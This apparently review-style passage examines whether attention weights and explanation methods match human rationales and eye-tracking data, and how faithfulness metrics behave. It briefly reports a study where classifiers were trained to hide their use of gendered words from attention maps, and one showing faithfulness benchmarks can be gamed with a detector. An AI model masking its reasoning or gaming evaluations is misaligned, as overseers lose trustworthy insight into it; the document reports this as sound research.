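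The table also slightly favors the networks, because human highlights have only two levels and so produce many ties. In the example, annotator B marks nothing that annotator A left out, but scores only 0.75 against A because "truly" ties with three unmarked words. The network scores higher even though it ranked "soup" above "truly". If we convert its weights to highlights by marking its top two words, "soup" and "wonderful", its score drops from 0.83 to 0.58. The gap between people and networks would therefore probably have been wider if the study had scored them on equal terms. The word-picking system has the same disadvantage as the annotators, since it also outputs ones and zeros.

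The network's score of 0.79 is higher than any score between two annotators, but it doesn't show that the network agreed with people better than they agreed with each other. On 50-word reviews, each annotator marked about 11 words, and all three agreed on about five. These averages imply that an annotator would score roughly 0.93 against the shared words, but only because her own highlights helped to define them. A fair comparison would need a fourth annotator.

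### Did the highlights record attention?

The workers highlighted words after they had decided on a sentiment, so their highlights are closer to a justification than to a record of attention. A worker may have noticed the microwaved chicken, weighed it and still called the review positive. She would have had little reason to highlight the chicken, because the instructions asked for words that indicated the sentiment she chose.

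The pilot pushed the data further in this direction. When a participant highlighted a negative sentence in a positive review, the researchers counted it as noise, though the participant had presumably attended to that sentence. They chose the method with less of this noise, which gave them cleaner support for the labels but probably a less complete record of what people noticed. Higher agreement is consistent with this reading, since people may agree more easily on the best reasons for a label than on everything they noticed.

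The paper's subtitle refers to whether humans and neural networks "focus on the same words", but for humans the study observed only what they chose to mark afterwards. Those marks are a justification rather than a record of attention, though for many purposes a clean justification is better.

### Lipton's transparency in the Yelp study

Cansu Sen and colleagues also write that "attention adds transparency", and say Lipton defined transparency as an overall understanding of why a model makes its decisions. But Lipton used the word for understanding *how* a model works, as a whole, in its parts or in its training. The paper's claim follows Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), but they were more specific. They called attention "partial" transparency in the sense of decomposability, because people can understand the weights, which are part of the model.

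Even that overstates what the weights explain, because a reader who knows that $h_7$ has a weight of 0.4 still can't interpret $h_7$, which is a long list of numbers. At best, the reader can understand the weighting step but not the rest of the calculation.

Comparing attention weights with human highlights tests plausibility rather than this kind of transparency, since the weights would be just as much a part of the calculation if they fell on commas. Elsewhere the paper more or less accepts this. It states that attention is not faithful and presents its own approach as a study of "human-like explanations".

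### The dispute over attention as explanation

The paper's flat statement that attention isn't faithful refers to a dispute that had started a year earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran two tests on trained networks, mostly text classifiers. They first compared attention weights with feature attributions computed from gradients and from the effect of leaving out each word. The two attribution methods agreed well with each other but poorly with attention. They then kept the rest of each network fixed and changed its attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They could usually find such weights easily. They argued that attention doesn't explain a network's answer if the network would have given the same answer while "attending" to quite different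 words.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored any mixing of information before the attention layer and asked only whether the weights showed which of the layer's own inputs mattered. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In one test on questions from Yahoo Answers, each input represented a whole sentence. In 8.7% of cases, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases, so the weights contained some information. But in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the label, which is surprising because most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Several sentences may each have been enough to identify the topic.

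Serrano and Smith also removed inputs in ranked order until the model's label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but in 10 of 16 models, ranking by gradient needed fewer than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and "by no means a fail-safe" one.

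Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with feature attributions but objected to their use of altered attention weights. A network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand yields a network that training might never have produced. It is also easy to find alternative weights for one text at a time. The average film review in their data had 179 words, and many different sets of 179 weights can produce the same score. They also wrote that people offer attention as one possible explanation, so the existence of another doesn't refute it.

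They proposed four tests. The simplest replaced the learned weights with equal ones. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews. A network that performs almost as well without learned weights is a poor test case for either side of the debate. The second test retrained each network from different random starting points. On one set of hospital records, this changed the weights considerably, which made Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less extreme.

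The third test used a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with fixed attention weights taken from the original network, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.863 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained useful information about words that another network could use.

The last test was a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. Instead of altering weights text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new network $a$ to imitate the original network $b$ while attending to different words. For each text, training minimized

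$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where the first term measures the difference between the two predictions, the second measures the difference between the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. This turned out to be possible, within limits. On film reviews, one such network performed as well as the original, with weights that differed from the original's by 0.405 on average, on a scale that ends at about 0.69. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed weights from a more extreme imitator on the word-by-word network, it scored only 0.700.

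Wiegreffe and Pinter's results partly support the paper they criticize. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that networks with different attention can make nearly the same predictions, and they advise caution to anyone using attention to find the one faithful explanation. Their best evidence in favour of attention, the word-by-word test, shows that the weights identify words useful for the task, but not that the original network's prediction depended on those words. The test suggests why a network's weights might resemble human highlights, since people also mark words useful for telling good reviews from bad ones.

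In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed dozens of contributions and found that whether attention counts as an explanation varied with the task. In a study by Vashishth and colleagues, changing the attention weights badly hurt performance when a model had to relate two texts, as in translation or natural language inference. When a model classified a single text, attention acted more like a gate, and the weights didn't explain the model's reasoning. The networks in the Yelp study classify single texts, and that study reports no test of whether they needed their attention weights. Bibal and colleagues also describe a comparison by Neely and colleagues in which several attribution methods agreed only slightly with one another. This weakens the one argument by Jain and Wallace that their critics had accepted, because poor agreement with gradients is weak evidence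 against attention if the other methods don't agree either.

Researchers still offer attention as an explanation, though some now add a test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and uses attention to score the case's sentences. The paper cites both sides of the dispute, calls the scores useful explanations, and then removes the highest-scoring sentences to see whether the predictions change. The removal test is the stronger evidence, and it would work equally well for sentences chosen another way.

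*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about interpreting attention in language models. A model told not to say a certain word sometimes says it anyway. In the cases where the model was most inclined to say the word, the word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model said it and 1.2% when it didn't, while "do not" received 0.6% both times. These figures are averages over many sets of attention weights, so they could hide differences in a few of them. Still, the paper's description of attention as a "routing" signal seems right, because a weight shows how strongly the model draws on a position but not what it takes from there or what later layers do with it.

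### Why resemblance to people cannot settle it

The dispute is about faithfulness, and Serrano and Smith point out that even a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation. Attention weights that showed what such a prediction depended on could match people's highlights less closely than weights that did not show it, as with the exclamation mark.

Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a gender bias and penalized them for putting attention on gendered words such as pronouns. The classifiers still used those words, but the words disappeared from the attention maps, and people who looked at the maps concluded that the classifiers were unbiased. Nobody trained the Yelp networks to hide the words they used, but the experiment shows that a classifier can have plausible attention weights and still make biased predictions, so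 we can't infer from plausible weights alone that a classifier is unbiased.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation without any training for it. The study compared people and 17 language models on pattern puzzles such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. Language models contain many *attention heads*, each computing its own set of weights. One large group of heads attended mostly to the symbol that stood out. In all 17 models, the attention of the heads most typical of this group correlated with where people looked, at 0.37 on average.

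The researchers then switched off some of the heads. One model with 5,120 heads started at 71.5% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 63.5% without the 800 heads most typical of the human-like group, to below 50% without 800 random heads, and to zero without the 800 heads that had the largest measured effect on the answer. Across the models, removing the human-like heads did less damage on average than removing random ones.

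These puzzles are very different from restaurant reviews, and the remaining heads may have compensated for some of the missing ones. In five of the eight patterns, the odd symbol was also the correct answer, so it isn't clear why people looked at it. But Pinier and colleagues found that some of the most important heads attended to that symbol too. They write that "attention location alone does not separate idle heads from working ones", and location is what a comparison with people measures.

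The Yelp study by Cansu Sen and colleagues is still useful because it supplies evidence from people. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that if an explanation only has to be plausible, people have to judge it, and Jain and Wallace hadn't asked any. The study's scores show how sensible readers would find a network's attention, at least for short reviews, but not whether the network relied on it.

### Does eye tracking do better?

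Eye tracking avoids two problems with the Yelp highlights. It records people while they read, before they have settled on a label to defend, and it gives each word a graded value instead of a one or a zero. Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, argue for eye tracking because ones and zeros can't show which of two highlighted words matters more.

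One study compared recordings of people reading film reviews and other short opinions with a classifier whose attention layer worked directly on single words, with no running summary to mix them. In "the film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", both people and the classifier focused on "mesmerizing". Across a whole collection of such sentences, about half of the four words with the most attention were the same for both, compared with about 40% in a second collection with more sarcasm. Random weights produced less overlap, but some overlap is likely by chance because a sentence may have only ten or twenty words.

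In current models, how closely attention matches human gaze depends heavily on how attention is measured. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with gaze recordings of 12 people who read 400 sentences from film reviews and 407 from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia sentences, the readers looked for relations between things such as people and places. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have attention heads in many stacked layers. Averages of the last layer's attention weights had little or no correlation with how long people looked at each word. *Attention flow*, which follows the weights through all the layers back to the input words, correlated much better, at about 0.6 for film reviews.

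Two much simpler methods predicted people's gaze on the film reviews even better than the transformers' attention did. One was the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements that takes no account of sentiment. The other was a list of word frequencies, used to predict that people look longer at rarer words. A match between gaze and attention is therefore weak evidence that a transformer judges reviews as people do. Training the model BERT to classify the reviews also made no significant difference to its match with gaze, although we would expect it to if the match came from the task.

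The same study tested how useful each ranking of words was to a classifier. The researchers started with no words, added them in order of importance, and measured how soon the classifier reached the correct label. The rankings from two small networks trained only for the task worked best, although they resembled human gaze much less than attention flow did. For film reviews, human gaze was about as useful as the E-Z Reader's predictions. People evidently don't read in the order that would be most efficient for classifying a sentence.

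In the later webcam study by Brandl and colleagues, recovering marked answers from gaze gave AUC scores of about 0.6 to 0.7, which seem to depend partly on the equipment. A group of volunteers whose webcams recorded more accurately reached median scores of 0.77 to 0.81. In a small laboratory group, tracking was much worse for people who wore glasses. Scores were also higher for answers near the start of a text, possibly because people stopped reading once they had found what they wanted.

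Layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the feature attribution methods in the study, recovered the marked answers with scores from about 0.67 to 0.96, often well above those for human gaze. The models had learned to output exactly these answers, whereas people also have to move their eyes through the rest of the text, so the higher scores don't suggest that the models' attention was more human-like.

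Brandl and colleagues nevertheless see a use for gaze as a low-cost substitute for highlights. They ranked five explanation methods by their match with gaze and again by their match with the marked answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.52 or higher for 9 of 12 combinations of model and language. With only five methods to rank, this is modest support. It also shows only that the two human measures tend to agree, so a method could do well on both and still be unfaithful to the model.

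Newer studies mostly use pictures and run into similar problems. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that its models' attention matched human gaze, but also that simply assuming people look at the centre of the picture predicted gaze well. The models still matched gaze after the researchers controlled for this tendency, and studies of text could run a similar check by controlling for rare words. In examples from *HumanVQA* (2026), people's gaze spread over the picture when they saw it before the question, and concentrated on the relevant parts when the question came first. This result is preliminary because each gaze map averages only three to five people, but it suggests that people's gaze can differ even when the picture and question are the same.

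### Long looks and hard words

The sentence about mesmerizing poetry shows how hard it is to tell a decisive word from a difficult one. "Mesmerizing" took up 33% of the total reading time. It is the strongest sign of praise in the sentence, but also the longest word and probably the rarest, so reading time alone can't show which of these properties held people's attention. People spent the next most time, 23%, on "achieves", which is very weak evidence of whether the film is good. "Often" got 16%, although it arguably weakens the praise. Conversely, a short, common word such as "not" may get only a glance, or none, and still reverse the label.

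Reading researchers use this sensitivity to difficulty deliberately. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (Jakobi, Reich and colleagues, 2026), a survey of eye-tracking data, describes studies that judge a text's readability by how often readers' eyes jump back to earlier words. Eye movements respond to word forms, grammar and meaning all at once, and they differ a lot between readers. Even the measured durations depend on the software that divides a recording into separate looks, because different settings can make a look begin and end at quite different times.

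In the webcam study, longer reading times went with less accurate answers. The correlation was fairly weak for English (−0.23) and stronger for German (−0.54). If long looks mainly meant that readers had found the evidence, we would expect a positive correlation. These figures are for whole texts, so they don't show that any particular long look reflected confusion. But an evaluation that rewards a model for matching total reading times will partly reward it for finding the words that gave people trouble.

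People may look longer at a word because it is evidence for their task or because it is hard to read. The clearest way to separate the two is to have people read the same sentence with and without the task, since a word that matters only for the task should get more time when people are doing it. The recordings used in the 2022 study by Brandl and colleagues include 48 sentences that people read both normally and while looking for relations. The two sets of reading times correlated at 0.72, so much of the pattern did not depend on the task. BERT's attention flow correlated at 0.69 with normal reading but only 0.62 with reading for the task, so it apparently best matched the part of human gaze that stays the same regardless of the task.

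## What does agreement with human rationales measure?

Agreement with human rationales measures how closely a model's highlight matches the words that people marked. An explanation method can match those words well and still misdescribe the model, but researchers often treat agreement as evidence that the description is accurate. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) scored five explanation methods against human rationales, which they call "ground truth", and reported the results as improvements in "local explanation fidelity".

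### Counting shared words

The ERASER benchmark has two scores for highlights and one for continuous weights. The simplest counts words. *Precision* is the share of the model's marked words that the annotator also marked, and *recall* is the share of the annotator's words that the model marked. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

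The second score uses *intersection over union* (IOU), the number of words that both the model and the annotator marked divided by the number that either marked. ERASER applies it to spans, unbroken runs of words. A span in the model's highlight counts as a match if its IOU with one of the annotator's spans is above 0.5. ERASER then computes F1 from matching spans instead of matching words. DeYoung and colleagues chose a loose threshold because one extra word rarely changes what a highlight means.

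Sometimes one word does change it. Sen and colleagues give the example of "He's not too bad", where an annotator justifies a positive label by marking "not", "too" and "bad". Compare two model rationales that each contain two of these words:

| Model rationale | Precision | Recall | F1 | IOU, all marked words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| "too", "bad" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

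The scores are identical, although the second rationale drops the negation and suggests a negative review. ERASER's span rule makes this worse by favoring the second rationale. "Too bad" is a single span covering two of the annotator's three words, so it passes the threshold. "Not" and "bad" are separate spans, each with an IOU of 0.33, so both fail.

For methods that give every word a weight, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It ranks the words by weight, computes precision and recall at each cut-off, and measures the area under the resulting curve. This is roughly the average of the precision at each word the annotator marked. If a method ranks the four words in the order "bad", "too", "He's", "not", the precision at the marked words is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the score is about 0.92. Swapping "too" and "not" leaves the score at 0.92, so it also doesn't distinguish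 the negation from other marked words.

An AUPRC also means little without a baseline, because random weights score higher when annotators mark a larger share of the text. On ERASER's multiple-choice questions about common sense, attention weights scored 0.606 and random weights scored 0.594. On its long medical reports, attention weights scored lower, at 0.506, but this was far above the 0.014 that random weights scored.

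Even the overlap scores can rank the same models differently. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' word-picking system on film reviews with and without human rationales. Training with the rationales raised the span score from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered the word score from 0.322 to 0.285. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) says these are still the standard measures and lists their weaknesses: the thresholds are fixed, the highlight scores ignore degrees of importance, and a model gets no credit for a different word with the same meaning.

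### Testing the words on the model

Researchers can compute all of these overlap scores without running the model again, but *sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness* require new runs. Sufficiency measures how well a prediction holds when the model is given only the rationale, and comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction's probability falls when the rationale is removed. DeYoung and colleagues defined sufficiency as a loss of probability, so lower was better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reversed the scale so that higher is better for both scores.

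Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text, $p(r)$ the probability it gives that label on the rationale alone, and $p(x \setminus r)$ the probability on everything else. Then

$$\text{Suff} = 1 - \max(0,\; p(x) - p(r)), \qquad \text{Comp} = \max(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus r)).$$

Suppose the model gives its label a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.7 on the rationale, 0.6 on the remaining text and 0.5 on an empty text. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.8 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. These scores have different baselines, which makes the first look good and the second poor. An empty highlight would already have a sufficiency of 1 − (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6, while comprehensiveness normally couldn't exceed 0.4, the drop in probability from the full text to an empty one.

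Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both scores by this drop, which they call the *null difference*:

$$\text{Suff}' = \frac{0.8 - 0.6}{1 - 0.6} = 0.5, \qquad \text{Comp}' = \frac{0.3}{0.4} = 0.75.$$

These are easier to interpret. The full text adds 0.4 to the model's confidence. The rationale alone adds half as much, and removing the rationale from the text takes away three quarters of the increase.

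The two scores can still disagree about which of two explanations is better, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Take an invented review, "Not good and never funny", which a classifier calls negative with a probability of 0.95:

| Highlight | Probability on the highlight | Probability on the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
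|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not good" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "Not", "never" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

In "not good and never funny", the words "not good" are enough for the label, but the classifier doesn't need them because "never funny" is also enough. "Not" and "never" mean little by themselves, but removing them leaves "good and funny". Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither sufficiency nor necessity is simply the wrong thing to score. Faithfulness means accurately representing what the model does, which doesn't settle whether highlighting words should mean that they were enough or that the model needed them. Anyone who uses one of the scores has to justify that choice for the case at hand.

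The method that agrees better with human rationales doesn't always score better on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. On ERASER's film reviews, attention weights matched human rationales better than LIME did, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280. But LIME scored better on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129, and slightly better on sufficiency. On the fact-checking and natural language inference data, LIME did better on all three measures. A researcher who chose a method by its agreement with people would therefore have picked the less faithful one for film reviews, at least as measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

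### How do people's own highlights score?

If human rationales are the standard for explanations, we might expect them to score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets: personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, full film reviews, single sentences from film reviews, reading comprehension, fact-checking and natural language inference. On each dataset, they trained two simple models (logistic regression and random forests) and two neural networks (an LSTM and RoBERTa). RoBERTa, a transformer, was nearly always the most accurate.

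Human rationales often scored badly. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. But their comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, at 0.3 to 0.5, than for the simple models, where it was very low.

Weaker models may score higher on sufficiency because their predictions change little when text is removed, rather than because human rationales fit them better. If a model gives its label a probability of 0.6 on the full text and 0.5 on an empty input, the probability can fall by only 0.1, so even an empty highlight has a sufficiency of 0.9. When Carton and colleagues corrected for the empty input, the advantage of weaker models disappeared. However, the correction divides by the null difference, which is the drop in probability from the full text to the empty input, so a small drop can produce very high scores. This happened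 on the film-review sentences, where logistic regression rarely gave a probability above 0.7.

The correction also explained a puzzling result in the Wikipedia data. The nearly empty rationales for harmless comments had appeared more sufficient than the marked attacks because RoBERTa predicts "no attack" when given an empty text. After the correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely better than an empty text.

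A fall in the model's confidence doesn't always mean a worse answer. On the reading-comprehension data, human rationales had an uncorrected sufficiency of 0.85, yet RoBERTa was more accurate when it saw only the rationale. On the film-review sentences, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, sometimes by enough to reverse a close comparison between two methods.

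### Incomplete rationales or a misleading measure?

Low scores have two possible explanations: the annotators left something out, or the measure misleads. Carton and colleagues give two examples of each.

| Text and label | Human rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Their diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997; supported | Leaves out the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 | Annotator |
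| Abusive Wikipedia comment; attack | One of two insults | 1.0 | 0.001 | Annotator |
| A man "sits" on a couch; the claim is that he is "laying" down; contradiction | "sits", "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 | Measure |
| "makes sense . have a good one ."; no attack | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 | Measure |

The first case is a real omission, because a release date supports the claim only if we know which album it belongs to. The second is less clear. The annotator did miss an attack, and the instructions required marking all of them. But one insult is enough to justify the label, and the low comprehensiveness shows only that the text contains another.

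How we interpret the couch example depends on what the score is meant to measure. Carton and colleagues fault the measure, since the two words are sufficient for any person and the model just hasn't learned that sitting rules out lying down. But sufficiency describes the model, and RoBERTa didn't predict a contradiction from those two words, so the score of 0.002 may be correct. The rationale justifies the label but does not fully explain the prediction. The score would be misleading only if someone used it to grade the annotator. In the last example, the score is misleading for either purpose, because the high sufficiency reflects the model's default answer rather than the comment.

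Carton and colleagues also devised a test of why a rationale scores as it does. They remove a growing number of random words from the rationale and track both scores. If sufficiency falls slowly, the rationale contains unnecessary words. If comprehensiveness then falls fast, those words were relevant but redundant, since returning any of them to the rest of the text lowers the score. For film reviews and personal attacks, human rationales were mostly redundant. In reading comprehension, where annotators had to mark several sentences that only work together, sufficiency fell fast and comprehensiveness slowly.

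Redundant evidence also affects overlap scores. When a rationale contains five phrases that each settle the label, a model may rely on only one and be entirely right, yet have low recall.

### What happens when words disappear?

Deleting words produces texts that the model never saw in training. Mihaila and colleagues give the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad". A two-word pair like "sits" and "laying" is even stranger, and RoBERTa may have failed to find a contradiction there partly because the input was so odd.

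When replacing words in a text lowers a model's confidence, the usual worry is that nobody can tell whether the cause was the missing information or the unfamiliar text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this worry is misplaced for a single trained model, because replacing the words did change the prediction. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. The model learned little or nothing about texts altered this way, so its response to them depends partly on its random starting weights and its designers' settings.

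They compared five ways of removing the same random words:

- cutting them out of the text;
- replacing them with a placeholder;
- replacing their representations with zeros;
- blocking the model's attention to them;
- averaging the predictions over plausible substitutes.

Replacing words with zeros rather than placeholders lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10 points more. Hase and colleagues then added copies of the texts with most words removed to the training data, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. With the retrained models, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations they could find for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 73 to 48 points out of 100. They take this drop as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had made the scores too easy to optimize. That seems likely, but the retrained models had also learned to predict from whatever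 evidence remained, which would lower comprehensiveness anyway.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer version of both scores. It keeps each word in place but blanks out part of its representation, depending on the word's importance. This makes the inputs less strange, though they still aren't natural text.

The way a test removes words can even determine which explanation scores best. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, compared three attribution methods on a sentiment classifier. One deletes each word in turn, one replaces it with likely alternatives, and the third fills the rest of the sentence with blanks. Each method scored best when the test altered the text the same way the method did. Ju and colleagues conclude that such a test is itself an attribution method, so its score measures how similar it is to the method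 being tested.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that developers could also cheat. (Lipton, who had asked for evidence that explanations achieve their objective, is a co-author.) The researchers added a detector that recognizes whether an input is a full text, a highlight or the remainder of a text without its highlight. For a full text, the system returns the original model's prediction. For a highlight it reports complete confidence in the label, and for a remainder it reports none. On ERASER's film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions on the full reviews. Even random highlights reached 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without this manipulation.

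Nobody would build that detector by accident, but the scores can mislead without any cheating. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give an example with two models that simply add up four inputs, each equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

The weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of each model. Edin and colleagues remove the inputs one at a time, most important first, and average the total fall in the output after each step. For $f_1$ the falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For $f_2$ the average is 0.90. The second explanation gets a better score only because its model depends mainly on one input. Carton and colleagues' correction wouldn't help, since both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all the inputs are removed.

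Edin and colleagues instead rescale each score to the range between the worst and best scores that any ordering of the words could achieve for that model and text. The best possible score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another on the same data, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first and quite poor for the second. They found eleven studies that had compared models without such a correction. Comparing explanations of the same model on the same text is safer because the limits are the same for both.

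### Why keep human judgement out?

These faults don't make agreement with people a better test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it can't test faithfulness at all, because people don't understand the model well enough to check an explanation of it. For the same reason, annotators can't supply a set of correct explanations to compare against.

They also rule out tests that depend on correct labels, because we need to explain a model's mistakes as much as its successes, and such tests bring in people's ideas about what the model *should* do. Suppose a classifier calls "He's not too bad" negative because of the word "bad". The faithful highlight is "bad", which gets an F1 of only 0.5 against the annotator's three words, so it would lose points for revealing the mistake that a developer needs to find. Sen and colleagues complain that research on overlap tends to ignore wrong predictions.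 Mihaila and colleagues excluded them deliberately, to test how well methods explain the model's "valid decision logic", but a model can predict the correct label without valid logic.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't accept better human performance as evidence either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would misrepresent which words the model used.

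People can sometimes check an explanation, so the premise that they can't is too strong. They can know what a model relies on without understanding all of it, as when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted question marks in film reviews, and anyone can read the weights of $f_1$. But this knowledge comes from building or inspecting the model. Annotators know only the text, so the argument still holds against the rationales they write.

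*LIME-LLM* reports that its method matched human rationales slightly better than Integrated Gradients did on 50 film-review sentences, with an AUC of 0.681 against 0.665. Mihaila and colleagues suggest that their method may therefore give a better map of the classifier's decision boundary. The difference is tiny, and even a larger one wouldn't support this. If the classifier relied on some words that people wouldn't mark, a method that found them would score lower.

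Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than demand perfect faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so someone will always find a case where it fails. One could therefore defend human rationales by arguing that they may be faithful enough to the model for some tasks.

### Tasks with one accepted basis

The reply works best where a task has only one accepted basis for the answer and the model is accurate. The model must then be using that basis, so an explanation that points to something else is probably wrong. Sen and colleagues similarly allow that overlap can help people decide whether to accept a spellchecker's corrections, but they say it gives moderators little information about hate speech.

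*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) uses English grammar as the accepted basis for judging explanations. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because "children" is. Earlier work had shown that a neural network could predict from the preceding words whether a verb was singular or plural with over 99% accuracy. Poerner and colleagues therefore expect a good explanation of a correct prediction to give the subject the highest score. A network could hardly get so many verbs right without tracking their subjects most of the time, so this reasoning is better than Jacovi and Goldberg suggest when they cite the paper as one that mixes up plausibility and faithfulness.

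Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, ran a larger version of the test. An explanation passes if its highest-scoring noun has the same grammatical number as the predicted verb. On newspaper sentences, a transformer chose the correct verb number 92% of the time. Smooth Gradient passed in 84% of cases and the plain gradient in 55%, which is about the same as picking a noun at random. Both methods explained the same model on the same sentences, so the gap must come from the methods. This is the best evidence for the reply and a good reason to distrust the plain gradient on this task.

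But the same experiments weaken the assumption that an accurate model uses the accepted basis. On sentences built to include a misleading noun, such as "the consultant that loves the parents", the transformer was right only 59% of the time. Evidently it could be accurate on newspaper text without finding the subject every time, perhaps because other nouns nearby often have the same number. So high accuracy supports the reply only if the test sentences rule out such shortcuts, as these did.

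In one of Ding and Koehn's examples, a smaller transformer read a passage beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery" and correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but all three explanation methods gave their highest score to "recovery", which is also singular. The methods may have been wrong, or the model may have used the wrong noun and got the right answer by luck. Either way, the explanations would fail a comparison with the actual subject.

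High agreement didn't guarantee stability either. For one of the older networks, an LSTM, Smooth Gradient passed the test on the misleading sentences 95% of the time and Integrated Gradients 89%. Ding and Koehn then swapped the nouns for others of the same kind, which shouldn't change how the model decides, and correlated the word scores before and after. Integrated Gradients, which had agreed less with grammar, was more consistent, with a correlation of about 0.7 against 0.5 for Smooth Gradient. Consistency is only a rough sign of faithfulness, though, since a model may treat the new nouns differently.

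Reading comprehension is a more striking case, because a person would be expected to read a question before answering it. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to choose between four answers, given a passage and a question, and it got 65.7% right. When they removed the questions, it still got 68.4% of those correct answers right. A human rationale would have to include the question, but for many of these answers a faithful explanation might give it almost no weight. This shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the accepted basis, though it doesn't refute the reply for very accurate models, because this model was only moderately accurate.

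Ju and colleagues nevertheless concede that agreement with human rationales can be informative. Many attribution methods are not trained on them, so if one of these methods consistently highlights the words people mark, the most likely reason is that the model responds to those words. We can't infer this when developers have trained the explanation to imitate people.

A mismatch is much harder to interpret. Poerner and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. One explanation of why it labeled a post as electronics marked the surname "Kolstad", which the human annotator had left unmarked. In that collection, 11 of the name's 13 appearances were in electronics posts, so the classifier had probably learned to associate it with the topic. The explanation was therefore probably right, but it would have scored lower on overlap with the human's annotation.

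## What changes when a model is trained on human rationales?

Training on human rationales reliably makes a model's attention more like human highlighting, but it has a weaker and less consistent effect on what the predictions depend on. Researchers had hoped that a classifier that learned to attend to phrases an annotator marked, such as "extraordinarily horrendous", would rely on them instead of question marks, and so make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar reviews. They also hoped its attention weights would better explain its labels.

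### How attention supervision works

The usual method is *attention supervision*, also called attention regularisation. The model needs human rationales only during training. Herrewijnen and colleagues illustrate the method with the review "I hate this movie", in which an annotator marked "hate". With BERT, it works as follows:

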